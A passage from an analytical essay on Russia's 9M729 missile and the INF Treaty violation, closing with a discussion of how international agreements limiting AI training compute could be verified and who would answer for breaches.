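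These estimates show that the missile could probably have exceeded the limit with full tanks, but not that Russia filled them. Moscow might have argued that a missile deliberately given less fuel had a "standard design" range below 500 kilometres, although few armies would have paid for a larger missile and a new launcher with ten kilometres less range.

Analysts also disagreed about where the missiles were. An intelligence source cited in February 2019 placed battalions at Shuya, north-east of Moscow, and Mozdok, in the North Caucasus. Luzin thought Luga, near St Petersburg, and Ussuriysk, in the Far East, much more likely, because he believed missiles carrying liquid fuel had to stay near the borders they were meant to cover. SIPRI discussed a deployment at Yelansky, in the Urals, which Luzin ruled out.

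### The missile over Ukraine

After the treaty ended, Putin promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of the formerly banned ranges in any region unless the United States did so there first. NATO governments rejected the offer because they believed Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Liang (2025) reports in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* that Washington told its allies in 2019 that Russia had four 9M729 battalions, and that the Federation of American Scientists has since found signs of a possible fifth. In October 2020 Putin offered to let inspectors verify that no 9M729s were in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania, in return for inspections of the American sites in Romania and Poland.

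Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025, citing American deployments that included Typhon launchers in the Philippines and Australia. In November 2024 it had already struck Ukraine with the Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile that the INF Treaty would have banned.

On 31 October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, gave the first confirmation that Russia had used the 9M729 in combat, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Russia had launched it 23 times since 21 August, and Ukraine had recorded two launches in 2022. A missile fired on 5 October flew more than 1,200 kilometres and killed four people in the Lviv region, The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reported. The Kremlin referred questions to the defence ministry, which did not answer them.

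Podvig noticed that regular use of the 9M729 began 17 days after the moratorium ended. In a comment quoted in The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine*, he inferred that the moratorium had been real after all. If so, Russia's armed forces were treating the 9M729 as a missile with a banned range, since the moratorium would not have covered a weapon limited to 480 kilometres. The timing could also be a coincidence, and the two launches in 2022 are evidence against his interpretation unless they were trials.

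The wreckage has made the identification fairly secure. Fragments were marked "9M729", and in Reuters' *Images suggest Russia deployed 9M729 in Ukraine* (2026), two experts said the photographs they examined strongly indicated that Russia had used the missile. *Russia struck Kyiv on May 24 with a rare 9M729 missile*, from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, reports that debris with the same marking was found in the grounds of a Kyiv school after an attack on 24 May 2026.

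The distance the missile flew is harder to verify than its type, because fragments do not show where it was launched. The figure of more than 1,200 kilometres comes from Ukraine, whose Prosecutor General's Office repeated it in writing in February 2026, The Jerusalem Post reported. Ukraine has an interest in the story, which Sybiha used to argue that Putin was showing disrespect to Trump. But the figure is well within the range The Insider calculated from the missile's size.

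Russia was also free to give the missile more fuel or a better engine after August 2019, so a flight in 2025 cannot prove what the 9M729 could do while the treaty was in force. But if the missile had complied with the treaty, Russian engineers would have had to more than double its range in six years, and Coats had described flights well beyond 500 kilometres before the treaty ended. It is much more likely that the missile Russia showed foreign officers in January 2019 could already fly a banned distance.

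## Did Putin order the 9M729 violation?

No order, minute or memoir has come to light that identifies who in Moscow decided to give the army's 9M729 missile a longer range than the INF Treaty allowed. Assessments of Putin's role therefore rely on what he and his ministers said about the treaty, the dates of the programme, and what he did after Washington complained to him in 2014. The dates are the most useful evidence because they make it very unlikely that the missile reached army units without Putin's consent, though they do not show who started the programme.

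### Complaints about the treaty

Putin was unhappy with the INF Treaty from his first year as president. In 2000, he and several top officers warned that Russia might leave it if the United States left the ABM Treaty, according to Mizin's *Saving the INF Treaty* (2018). They called the INF Treaty a relic of the Cold War that denied Russia weapons many other countries had. Russian officials repeated both complaints, about American missile defences and about the missiles of Russia's neighbours, for the next thirteen years.

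Sergei Ivanov, defence minister until February 2007, pressed the point hardest. He had raised a possible withdrawal with his American counterpart by early 2005, and an op-ed in The Moscow Times that set out the American case dates the first approaches by senior Russian officials to 2004. At a NATO meeting in Seville in February 2007, he raised it again with Robert Gates, the former CIA official who had publicised the Krasnoyarsk radar and was now the American defence secretary. Gates described the conversation to the Senate in 2015, according to the Washington Free Beacon. Ivanov complained that the United States and Russia were the only countries that could not have such missiles, and said Russia would put its own in the south and east, facing Iran and China. Gates told him Washington would not support the idea. He told the senators he had not been sure he believed the part about Iran and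 China.

Ivanov soon made the idea public. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) noted with surprise that he and Yury Baluyevsky, the chief of the General Staff, called for leaving the treaty only days after Putin had spoken eloquently about respect for international law. That October, Putin told Gates and the secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, that Russia would find it difficult to stay in unless other countries joined, according to Agence France-Presse's *Russia threatens to leave missile treaty* (2007). In a joint statement at the United Nations, the two governments asked the rest of the world to give up these missiles, but nothing came of it.

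In June 2013 Putin told representatives of the defence industry that the Soviet decision to give up the missiles had been "questionable at best", in Mizin's translation. A few days later Ivanov, by then Putin's chief of staff, went further on television, saying that he had never understood why Moscow signed the treaty. Like the General Staff, he said, he was puzzled that everyone except Russia and the United States could have such weapons (Interfax, *Russia honoring INF treaty, but this can't last endlessly*, 2013).

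These statements show that Putin and Ivanov wanted to be free of the treaty. They are weaker evidence that either man ordered a violation, because Russia could have withdrawn legally on six months' notice and its leaders kept threatening to do so. Anyone who argues that they ordered one has to explain why they would cheat instead. Coats suggested in 2018 that Moscow wanted to keep the United States bound by the treaty while quietly building its own force. The Americans had based such missiles in Western Europe in the 1980s, and Gorbachev recalled in a statement published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2019) that the treaty had kept weapons capable of a "decapitation strike" away from Russia's borders. A Russian leader who remembered this had a good reason to stay in the treaty and cheat, even though Ivanov argued publicly that the United States had no use for such missiles except in a war with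 Mexico or Canada.

The timing of the 2013 remarks is also suggestive. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Breaches INF Treaty, U.S. Says* reports that Rose Gottemoeller first raised the suspected violation with Russian officials that May. Putin disparaged the treaty in front of arms manufacturers about a month later, though the complaint may not have reached him by then. Ivanov is harder to excuse, because he said on television that Russia was honouring the treaty and had been defence minister when, by Coats's estimate, work on the missile probably began.

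### When did the programme begin?

Milton Leitenberg, the historian of the Soviet biological weapons programme, traces the violation to a decision by Putin in about 1999. In *Putin and the Undoing of the INF Treaty*, Leitenberg (2019) worked backwards from a first outdoor test that he dated to 2013, allowing five or six years for testing components indoors, another five or six for design, and one for the decision itself. Yeltsin made Putin head of the Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, in March 1999. In April, Putin chaired a meeting that took at least four major decisions, at least one of them secret. Leitenberg presumes that one of the decisions was about the missile.

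The calculation has several problems. Leitenberg's intervals add up to between 11 and 13 years, which, counted back from 2013, puts the decision in 2000 to 2002. More seriously, 2013 was the year the United States complained, and American officials believed that the tests had begun as early as 2008. Counting back from 2008 puts the decision between 1995 and 1997, when Yeltsin was president and Putin had no say in defence policy. The intervals are also too long for this missile, because Novator was already working on the Kalibr, the naval missile that the 9M729 closely resembles. The 1995 to 1997 range does fit Luzin's date for Russia's return to long-range cruise missiles in general, so Leitenberg's method may have dated the origin of the whole family. Nobody has published any of the secret decisions of April 1999.

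*The INF Treaty*, an article in the US Air Force journal Strategic Studies Quarterly, dates Putin's turn to covert violation to after 2007, when the Kremlin had failed to persuade other countries to join the treaty. This can be reconciled with Coats's view that development had probably started by the mid-2000s, because the treaty allowed research and development on banned missiles and prohibited only producing, possessing and flight-testing them. Novator could therefore have designed a long-range missile for the army in 2005 without violating the treaty. The breach began with the first flight, around 2008, and a decision to flight-test the missile could well have followed the diplomatic failure of 2007.

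This makes it harder to attribute the original decision to one man. If the first flights took place after May 2008, Dmitry Medvedev was president and Putin was his prime minister, as they remained until May 2012. Putin was still the more powerful of the two, and few people doubt that he could have stopped a missile programme, but Medvedev had formal authority over the armed forces. Coats said that Novator "was tasked" with the missile, but not by whom. The wording suggests an order from a customer, presumably the Defence Ministry, and is weak evidence that the design bureau did not act by itself.

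### What the General Staff had lost

Russian officers had their own reasons to want the missile. Leitenberg writes that the military leadership of 1987 fiercely and unanimously opposed the INF Treaty and felt that Gorbachev and Shevardnadze had "forced" it "down their throats". Marshal Akhromeyev helped Gorbachev overcome their resistance, although he agreed with his colleagues about the SS-20, the mobile missile that had most alarmed Western Europe.

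The two most painful losses were the SS-23 and the SS-20s in Asia. Soviet officers maintained that the SS-23 could fly only about 400 kilometres, which would have put it below the treaty's limit, but Gorbachev gave it up anyway. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs, which Michael Krepon quotes on Arms Control Wonk, that the SS-20s in Asia were part of Soviet defences against China and against American bases in Japan and the Indian Ocean, so surrendering them was "a major concession". Ivanov returned to the mission of those SS-20s 20 years later, when he talked to Gates about missiles facing China.

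Gorbachev complained in 2019 that senior Russian officials sometimes lamented the destruction of the missiles and said the country could still use them. According to the Interfax report, the General Staff was still asking in 2013 why it could not have what other armies had.

Krepon built his explanation on this resentment. He thought the General Staff wanted to regain what Gorbachev had conceded, and that Putin agreed. He called this speculative but said he would hold the view until new information changed his mind. He reasoned mainly by analogy with the Krasnoyarsk radar, where the armed forces wanted something the treaty forbade, a senior leader took their side, and officials prepared a cover story that was partly true. In this analogy, Ivanov would correspond to Ustinov, a defence minister with direct access to the top who shared the military's view of the treaty.

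Krepon's explanation fits the known dates better than Leitenberg's, partly because Krepon gives so few dates himself. He does not say when Putin agreed, or to what. Agreeing to a flight test in 2008 or a deployment in 2016 would have broken the treaty, but agreeing to a design study in 2005 would not. The generals' resentment of the treaty is also poor evidence of how they acted, since many officers who hated it in 1987 spent the next four years destroying missiles under American inspection.

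Romeo Squared, a military affairs blog by someone who had lectured on the subject at the Danish defence academy, suggests a motive that depends less on old grievances. It argues that Russia wanted an equivalent of the Tomahawk, an accurate American cruise missile with a conventional warhead. The United States can launch Tomahawks from its large navy. Russia is mostly landlocked and cannot afford enough ships, so it needed to put such missiles on trucks. The treaty banned this even for non-nuclear missiles. On this view the treaty had come to favour the United States in a way nobody had intended in 1987. Any General Staff planning seriously for war with NATO would have noticed this, whoever was president.

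### A naval missile on the wrong launcher?

Podvig has been the most persistent doubter that the violation was part of a grand plan. In 2015 he suggested on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that the missile was a naval one that Russia had tested from the wrong kind of launcher. He considered such an accidental violation much more plausible than open disregard for the treaty. He pointed out that American officials had repeatedly said the missile was not part of the Iskander system. He also thought Russia had little to gain, because it could already cover Europe with missiles fired from ships.

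This had some support at the time. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman, said at a hearing in April 2014 that Russia claimed to have tested a new missile for use at sea. But he said the Russians had used what looked like an operational launcher for ground forces, which the exemption for naval tests did not cover. Unlike Podvig, he thought they were developing a version for land.

Podvig also reported the best evidence against his own theory. A Russian bureau that builds guidance systems for cruise missiles had mentioned in a report that the state had completed acceptance trials of a "ground-based system" that included the 9M729. He conceded that this made the 9M729 a very good candidate for the illegal missile but thought it did not fit the American claims. The 9M729 later turned out to be the missile the Americans meant.

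By February 2017, when newspapers reported that the missile was in service, Podvig had changed his position only slightly. He told Bodner (2017), in *Russia's Alleged Nuclear Missile Treaty Violation*, that he was fairly confident it was not "a blatant, deliberate violation". Russia might have interpreted the treaty differently, he said, or might not have checked, since "legal oversight has never been a strength of the Russian military". This momentum explanation is believable for the first tests, because Novator was developing several similar missiles at the same site and its engineers could adapt a working naval missile for the army with few changes.

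A mistake is a much less convincing explanation for what came later. A test crew can use the wrong launcher by accident, but an army does not accidentally buy a new four-missile launcher, train battalions on it and send them to bases. The Russian defence has also been inconsistent. According to Mizin, Russian officials at a meeting of the treaty's verification commission in December 2017 answered the American details about test dates and places by citing Article VII(11), the exemption for missiles that are not meant for use on land. A year later the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, insisted that the 9M729 had never flown a banned distance. The exemption could not cover tests of the 9M729, because the army had already deployed it. If the flights were naval tests of another missile, Russia has never said which one.

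Podvig commented on Ryabkov's briefing in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2018). He thought Russia believed it was complying, or at least had "plausible deniability", because it had not tested the missile to a banned range, though he noted that this was not enough under the treaty. He accepted that Russia might be "technically in violation" but thought the breach was not grave enough to justify ending the treaty. His view leaves open who was responsible. Deniability usually takes some planning, and if Moscow arranged the tests so that it could deny them, as Coats alleged, somebody there had read the treaty carefully.

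Mizin also doubts that Moscow broke the treaty deliberately. He suspects brinkmanship, perhaps to make Washington more flexible on missile defence. Threats to leave the treaty fit this explanation well. The Polish research institute OSW (2013) predicted in June 2013 that Moscow would use such threats to try to stop the United States from putting interceptors in Romania and Poland. But the missile could not serve that purpose while it was secret, and Russia did not admit it existed until Washington published its name in November 2017.

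### What Putin knew after July 2014

The International Business Times reported that the American secretary of state, John Kerry, raised the violation by telephone with his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, on Sunday 27 July 2014, and that the American embassy in Moscow delivered a letter from President Obama to Putin. The New York Times' *U.S. Says Russia Tested Cruise Missile, Violating Treaty* (2014) dated the letter to Monday. On Thursday General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, assured his American counterpart that Moscow was committed to the treaty. The White House said Obama and Putin discussed it by telephone on Friday.

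From that week Putin knew that the United States accused Russia of testing an illegal ground-launched cruise missile, and so did the two men whose institutions would have to answer the charge. The Washington Free Beacon reported that Russia flew the missile again on 2 September 2015, staying under the treaty's limit. The first unit did not go to an operational base until December 2016, more than two years after the letter.

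Those two years are the strongest evidence against Putin. Even if the General Staff and Novator began the programme without telling him, he had plenty of time to ask about it and stop it before any soldiers received the missile. He could also have frozen the deployment while diplomats argued. Gorbachev did something similar in 1987, when he halted construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar, which he had inherited, without admitting a violation. Under Putin, the programme instead went from tests to mass production.

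The Kremlin also denied receiving complaints that it must have known about. In February 2017, after the reports of deployment, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that nobody had formally notified Russia of any compliance problem under the treaty. But Obama had written to Putin about a compliance problem in 2014, and the two governments had met in Geneva to discuss it three months before Peskov spoke. Peskov may have meant that Washington had not yet complained about the deployment itself, but his statement was at best misleading.

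General Selva confirmed the deployment to Congress in March 2017 and said that the Russians had "deliberately deployed it in order to pose a threat to NATO", as quoted by the Hudson Institute. The deployment was deliberate, as any missile deployment is, but his testimony is less useful for establishing who was responsible, because he did not say whether "the Russians" meant Putin or the General Staff. He also published no evidence for the motive.

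Putin could have known about the accusation without knowing that it was true. He may have asked the Defence Ministry about the missile and been given the range that Russian officials later stated in public, 480 kilometres. Or his officials may have told him, wrongly but plausibly, that the missile was lawful as long as nobody tested it beyond 500 kilometres. American officials at first made it easier to mislead him by withholding details, but by 2017 they had given Moscow enough to identify the missile. After that, Putin could have remained deceived only if he showed no curiosity about a missile that was threatening one of Russia's most important treaties.

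Putin seems to follow arms control in detail. *Negotiating with Putin's Russia* (Albertson 2021) examines a speech that Putin gave to the Russian parliament in April 2000, soon after he took office, to win approval for a treaty on strategic weapons. Putin discussed the flying hours of bomber crews, the age of particular missiles and the state of the Ukrainian factories that had built them. He also pointed out that the treaty did not limit sea-launched cruise missiles. Albertson concludes that Putin regards anything a treaty does not specifically limit as open to competition. Albertson also counts the 9M729, like the Krasnoyarsk radar, as "knowing circumvention and violation". He was a participant on the American side, having worked on INF compliance at the State Department from 2015 to 2018. The speech predates the missile, but it is good evidence of Putin's attention to detail.

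Putin probably decided between July 2014 and December 2016 to keep, deploy and defend the 9M729. This does not show whether he ordered the design, knew about the first flights or chose how to hide them. He may have learned of the programme from Obama's letter and decided to continue it.

### Who can object in Moscow now

The Soviet Foreign Ministry had a seat on the Big Five and its working group, where its officials could argue with generals and industrialists. CNA found in 2024 that Russia does not appear to have a comparable process devoted to arms control. The president and his administration set the political strategy, partly through the Security Council, and coordinate the agencies. The Foreign Ministry handles diplomatic strategy and leads delegations. Intelligence officials, industry leaders and civilian experts may contribute. The military's influence depends on its relations with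 the political leaders and on how far it can monopolise information and keep civilians out.

*Mission Impossible* (Blank, 2018) quotes the Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer, who described a General Staff that is largely free of political constraints. Because it runs military intelligence, it controls most of what other officials learn about foreign threats and weapons procurement. Former intelligence officers told Felgenhauer that the General Staff had used this position in Soviet times to mislead the Kremlin about Western strength, and he saw signs that it still did. The paper also quotes Alexei Arbatov, a leading Russian arms control expert, who complained in 2011 of the "purely formal character" of political supervision over military policy. If they are right, a missile could be well into development before the president understood what it was.

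Waller and Gorenburg (2024), in *The Central Brain of the Russian Armed Forces*, describe a more obedient General Staff. It drafts the armed forces' long-term plans and shapes what they buy, so it would naturally have a role in any missile programme. But the president appoints its chief directly, and the chief does not have the final word on anything above the level of military operations. Gerasimov has held the post since 2012 and owes it to Putin. Albertson similarly argues that arms control in Russia runs from the top down, though he accepts that agencies compete for the president's attention. He adds that over two decades Putin has filled the bureaucracy with like-minded people.

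Felgenhauer was writing in 2005, about when the 9M729 programme started, while Waller and Gorenburg were describing the system as it stood in 2024. Both accounts may be right for their time. Putin has certainly given himself direct contact with the weapons programmes since 2005. In the Kremlin's *Meeting on defence industry development* (2016), he called his regular sessions with the Defence Ministry and arms manufacturers essential, and said they were using them to adjust plans for rebuilding the armed forces. That meeting took place in May 2016, after Obama's letter and before the first deployment, and American missile defences were on the agenda. The published opening remarks do not mention the 9M729, but people who could tell Putin about it were present.

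The Foreign Ministry has no equivalent. Lavrov's officials can learn about a weapon from the Defence Ministry, the president or an American complaint, and no standing committee requires anyone to tell them sooner. The day Obama's letter arrived, the ministry announced that Washington had offered no proof. In November 2018 Ryabkov said that the modernisation had mainly concerned the warhead. Podvig noticed that this was hard to reconcile with other evidence that the missile was considerably longer than its predecessor. Ryabkov may have known that his account was wrong, or he may have been repeating what the Defence Ministry told him. Either way, a Russian diplomat's sincere denial is now even weaker evidence than it was in Dobrynin's day.

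In a televised meeting with his foreign and defence ministers in February 2019, Putin suspended the INF Treaty, announced work on new missiles and told both men not to start disarmament talks with Washington (Reuters, *Putin Says Russia Suspends INF Nuclear Deal With U.S*, 2019). He may have settled this with them beforehand, but he clearly wanted the public to see him giving the orders.

### Russia's conduct since 2024

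Putin has continued to take the lead in public. In June 2024 he told the Security Council that Russia needed to start producing missiles of the formerly banned ranges and then decide where to put them, the Associated Press reported. A year later The Moscow Times reported a deputy foreign minister's hint that the moratorium on deployment might end. The Foreign Ministry announced its end in August 2025, and within weeks the army was regularly firing 9M729s at Ukraine. That order of events looks like central direction, with the ministry and the army acting on Putin's decision.

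Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, told Tenisheva (2025), in *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change?*, that Russia did not need to announce the end of its moratorium because it had in effect dropped it by launching the Oreshnik in November 2024. Ukraine also recorded two launches of the 9M729 in 2022. Russia had again used missiles before changing its official policy, but this time Putin himself boasted about the Oreshnik, so nobody could suggest that the army had fired it without his knowledge.

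An earlier episode is better evidence of who controls the 9M729. When Putin proposed mutual inspections in October 2020, he also offered to keep the missile out of all of European Russia if NATO took reciprocal steps. The arms control expert Andrey Baklitskiy called the moratorium proposal a concrete one that Russia was willing to discuss. Podvig thinks the war in Ukraine might have been averted if Washington had taken the proposal seriously, which seems optimistic. But Putin was prepared to bargain with a weapon that the General Staff had waited decades to get back, and no general is known to have objected. This fits Albertson's picture of Putin as an opportunist better than the idea that his generals had presented him with a fait accompli. It is also consistent with Putin having inherited a useful missile and wanting something in return for giving it up.

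Russia has used the 9M729 over Ukraine as a conventional long-range weapon, which is what Romeo Squared predicted the army wanted, and it was still doing so in May 2026. These strikes make it easier to believe that the demand for the missile came from the armed forces. They don't show who agreed to meet that demand in the 2000s, and the Kremlin is unlikely to say. When reporters asked about Putin's decision on deploying the newly permitted missiles, Peskov told them not to expect an announcement, because defence was "a sensitive and non-public matter".

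## Would an AI agreement be broken by governments or by firms and agencies?

No treaty in force in late 2026 limits how much computing power a country may use to train AI or lets foreign inspectors into its data centres. Governments have issued general statements, and AI companies have made mostly voluntary safety promises, with a mixed record of keeping them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists cases in which leading developers fell short of commitments to invest in safety, suppressed whistleblowers or rushed out products. These cases broke no treaty, but they are a reason not to assume that only governments would cheat on an AI agreement.

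Researchers have nevertheless drafted possible agreements in some detail. To write the inspection rules, they had to decide whom inspectors would be looking for, so the drafts show whom they distrust.

### Whom the drafters suspect

The fullest draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs and move AI chips into monitored sites. It names two main threats, countries that stay outside and covert state-backed projects in member countries. It treats companies and individuals mainly as a matter for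 each country's own police. Each government would collect the chips on its territory, and foreigners would check that it had done so honestly.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also treat the state as the party under suspicion and assume that it will cheat if it can get away with it. They consider the armed forces and intelligence agencies the hardest case, because an inspection that proved an army was obeying the rules might also show a rival how to attack it. They add that a government can show foreigners its laws and even its prosecutions, but can hardly prove that it isn't secretly acting against those laws.

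Baker and colleagues allow that either a government or a private institution might violate an agreement, but they want methods that would work against a state determined to hide something. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus on AI development that involves a state, though they think the same methods could help a government regulate its companies.

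Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, focuses more on why a state would cheat. He thinks a government is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, for example because it has no plausible way out if its view of the risks changes. The INF Treaty doesn't fit this argument well, since Russia violated it despite having a legal way out. Finke expects companies to focus on meeting the conditions for lifting the limits, regardless of what those conditions were meant to achieve. That would not be a breach, but Soviet officers did something similar when they shaped treaty definitions around their own weapons.

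All these proposals deal with governments that deceive other governments, and some also deal with companies that deceive their own governments. They contain much less about a ministry that deceives its own head of government, as Soviet officials did over biological weapons.

### How to catch a company, an army or a government

Scher and colleagues would limit training runs, the computations that set a model's internal parameters, by their number of arithmetic operations. They would ban runs above 10^24 operations. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would have to keep the chips at a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach 10^24 operations.

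The paper rates its detection methods separately for finding chips at home and for checking on another government. The table gives some of these ratings, which are judgments, not test results.

| Method | Finding chips that firms or individuals hide from their own government | Finding chips that a government hides from other governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Very useful for clusters of 1,000 chips or more | Very useful for all clusters above the limit |
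| Monitoring electricity use | Some use from 10,000 chips | Very useful from 10,000 chips |
| Interviews with staff | Very useful from 100 chips | Some use |
| Sting operations | Very useful for small clusters | Not used |
| Whistleblowers | Some use | Very useful |

A government can question suspects or pose as a buyer to find a smuggler, but this is harder in a rival's territory, where the police may be protecting the secret. An employee who reports the violation may be the best source available there, as Pasechnik was for the Soviet biological programme. Scher and colleagues propose voiding any contract that stops staff from reporting violations, offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and treating retaliation as a violation in itself.

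They also rate mandatory reporting as very useful against governments, which is surprising, because a government with a secret project would leave it out of the report. The report is useful mainly for comparison with sales records and satellite pictures.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three rely on equipment, namely security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Together the layers would have to show that owners of declared chips were reporting their use truthfully and that nobody was hiding other chips. The equipment would be a strong check on a company in a known data centre, once engineers have solved the remaining security problems. But a power sensor works only where someone has installed it, and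 Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat would choose the weakest part of the system. Detecting an undeclared site would therefore depend heavily on the human layers, and whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

Counting chips helps against any violator. Harack and colleagues note that the number of chips is known and finite, so the more of them a country can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be. The count could still be wrong if someone were making chips in secret.

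Military and intelligence agencies would probably get special treatment. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, sensitive facilities might have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less freely. Harack and colleagues suggest research on data centres in containers, which an army could move to secret locations while monitoring continued. They expect governments under inspection to prefer indirect checks, in which foreigners assess the domestic regulator instead of visiting the sites. Indirect checks might expose a regulator that failed to police companies, but few civilian regulators could make their own country's army let them in.

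The strongest tool against a government would be a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. Scher and colleagues propose giving the host country 24 hours to grant access and allowing up to 20 such inspections a year in any one country. But every member of an Executive Council would have to approve each inspection, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, though a veto would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues note that governments could presume a violation when a country refuses to cooperate, as they do with nuclear materials, but the accuser would still have no evidence from the site.

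### Who answers for a breach in law

Under international law, a state can be responsible for a violation whether a leader or an official decided on it. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the General Assembly annexed to a resolution that December. These articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. The Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) explains how to apply them.

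A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, which include ministries, armed forces and intelligence agencies. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it acts in its official capacity. Gorbachev could not have cleared the Soviet Union of responsibility for the Krasnoyarsk radar by proving that Ustinov had hidden the facts from the Politburo.

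By contrast, a private company's conduct counts as the state's under Article 8 only if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that financing, training and equipping Nicaraguan rebels did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. According to the Commission, state ownership of a company does not by itself make the company's conduct the state's. Article 11 also covers private conduct that a government later acknowledges and adopts as its own. The standard example is the 1979 occupation of the American embassy in Tehran, which became an act of the Iranian state once Iran's leaders approved it and kept it going.

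Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, reproduced in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, goes further. It makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or private organisations carry them out, and requires states to authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. On the usual reading, a government answers for a private satellite company as it would for its own space agency. Völkerrechtsblog's *129 words and the weight of worlds* discusses a narrower reading, in which a state answers only for activities that the general rules already attribute to it. If that is right, Article VI adds much less. Anyone who copies its wording into an AI treaty should say which reading they intend.

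Scher and colleagues take a third approach by writing the duty to control companies into the agreement. Each country promises to "ensure" that all clusters above the limit within its jurisdiction are at declared sites. If a company hid one, the country would probably have broken its promise, even though the company's act was not an act of the state. The promise on training is weaker because a country agrees not to conduct banned runs and "not to permit" others to conduct them. A government that knew nothing about a company's run could argue that it had not permitted it.

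### An invented example: the weather centre

Suppose a country has joined an agreement on these terms. Its defence ministry wants to train a model to plan the supply of spare parts, and the run will take 8 × 10^23 operations. This is below the banned level, so the ministry could lawfully train the model at the country's declared data centre. But it would have to show foreign inspectors its code and data and wait for their approval. The centre also charges high fees, and the inspectors have slowed the connections between its chips to make secret training harder.

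The ministry also runs a weather centre with chips equal to 1,000 H100s, which it bought before the agreement. The run would take a little over nine days on those chips. A deputy minister decides to use them, leaves the site off the national register and has the work recorded as forecasting. The record is partly true, because the centre does produce forecasts. As with the radar, the official chooses the unlawful site to save money.

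A compliance officer objects, and the deputy minister threatens to dismiss him. The minister signs a budget that includes "forecasting improvements" without asking what they are. The prime minister approves the whole defence budget. The foreign ministry sends the register abroad and believes it is complete. Perhaps thirty engineers and managers know what the chips are doing, though most have never read the agreement.

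At this point no top leader has knowingly approved a breach, so the breach is not a central choice. If a foreign government complains, the prime minister asks for the facts, and the government keeps evading the complaint, the decision to continue is a central choice.

The country is liable from the start because the ministry is a state organ. Under Article 7, it is liable even though the deputy minister broke his own government's rules. The foreign ministry's good faith is no defence. If the ministry had hired a private company to do the training, the country would still be liable under Article 8, because the company would have been acting on the state's instructions. If a company had done the training alone, the country would be answerable mainly for failing to ensure that the cluster was declared.

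An inspector would have trouble finding the site from above. A thousand H100s draw about 700 kilowatts, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes, which is normal for a government computing centre. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful for sites this size and do not list electricity monitoring as a method for them. Sales records are the best lead, because the ministry bought chips that are not on the register, but one of the thirty people might also talk.

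Once inside, inspectors could prove the first breach by counting the chips. The weather label would not help the ministry, because the draft requires a country to declare any sufficiently powerful cluster, whatever its use. Moscow had more room to argue under the ABM Treaty, which made an exception for satellite tracking. But Scher and colleagues let the coalition's technical staff approve exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, so countries could still argue about a cluster's purpose when seeking an exception.

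The training run would be harder to prove. Nobody had installed sensors, and the ministry could have deleted the logs and moved the finished model. Evidence about who gave the order would be in the ministry's files or in people's memories, and the inspectors would have no obvious right to the files. They could show that the country had broken the agreement without learning whether the prime minister knew about the run.

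That gap could be dangerous. Under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Other countries may respond to credible evidence of this with "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, provided these are proportionate and a last resort. A deputy minister who wanted to save money on a spare-parts model could still cause a crisis. Foreign governments would see an undeclared site and a false label, and the rules would require them to assume the worst, as some American officials did about the radar.

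### Soviet design bureaus and AI companies

The example uses a ministry because the radar belonged to one, but private companies do most of the leading AI work, which weakens the comparison in several ways.

A state-owned Soviet design bureau could build a weapon that nobody outside the government ever saw. An AI company usually has to sell its products, which means letting outsiders use them. Its technical staff can also leave for a competitor, and there are fairly few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000. But Baker and colleagues warn that checks on public products would miss models that a company used only internally, for example in its own research. A company could train an illegal model to speed up its engineers without ever selling it.

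A private company also has more to fear from its government, which can fine it or send in the police. No Soviet minister faced an independent regulator. But a government may be reluctant to punish a company it depends on. Baker and colleagues report that technology lobbyists in Washington appear to have turned Congress against regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Soviet arms manufacturers made similar arguments about American competition.

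Chips make the largest practical difference. The Soviet Union could build a radar with its own factories, but the most advanced AI chips pass through a few companies in several countries. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that builds the machines that print them. Most hidden projects would therefore leave traces with foreign suppliers, though these traces are far from complete. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which also has its own chip industry.

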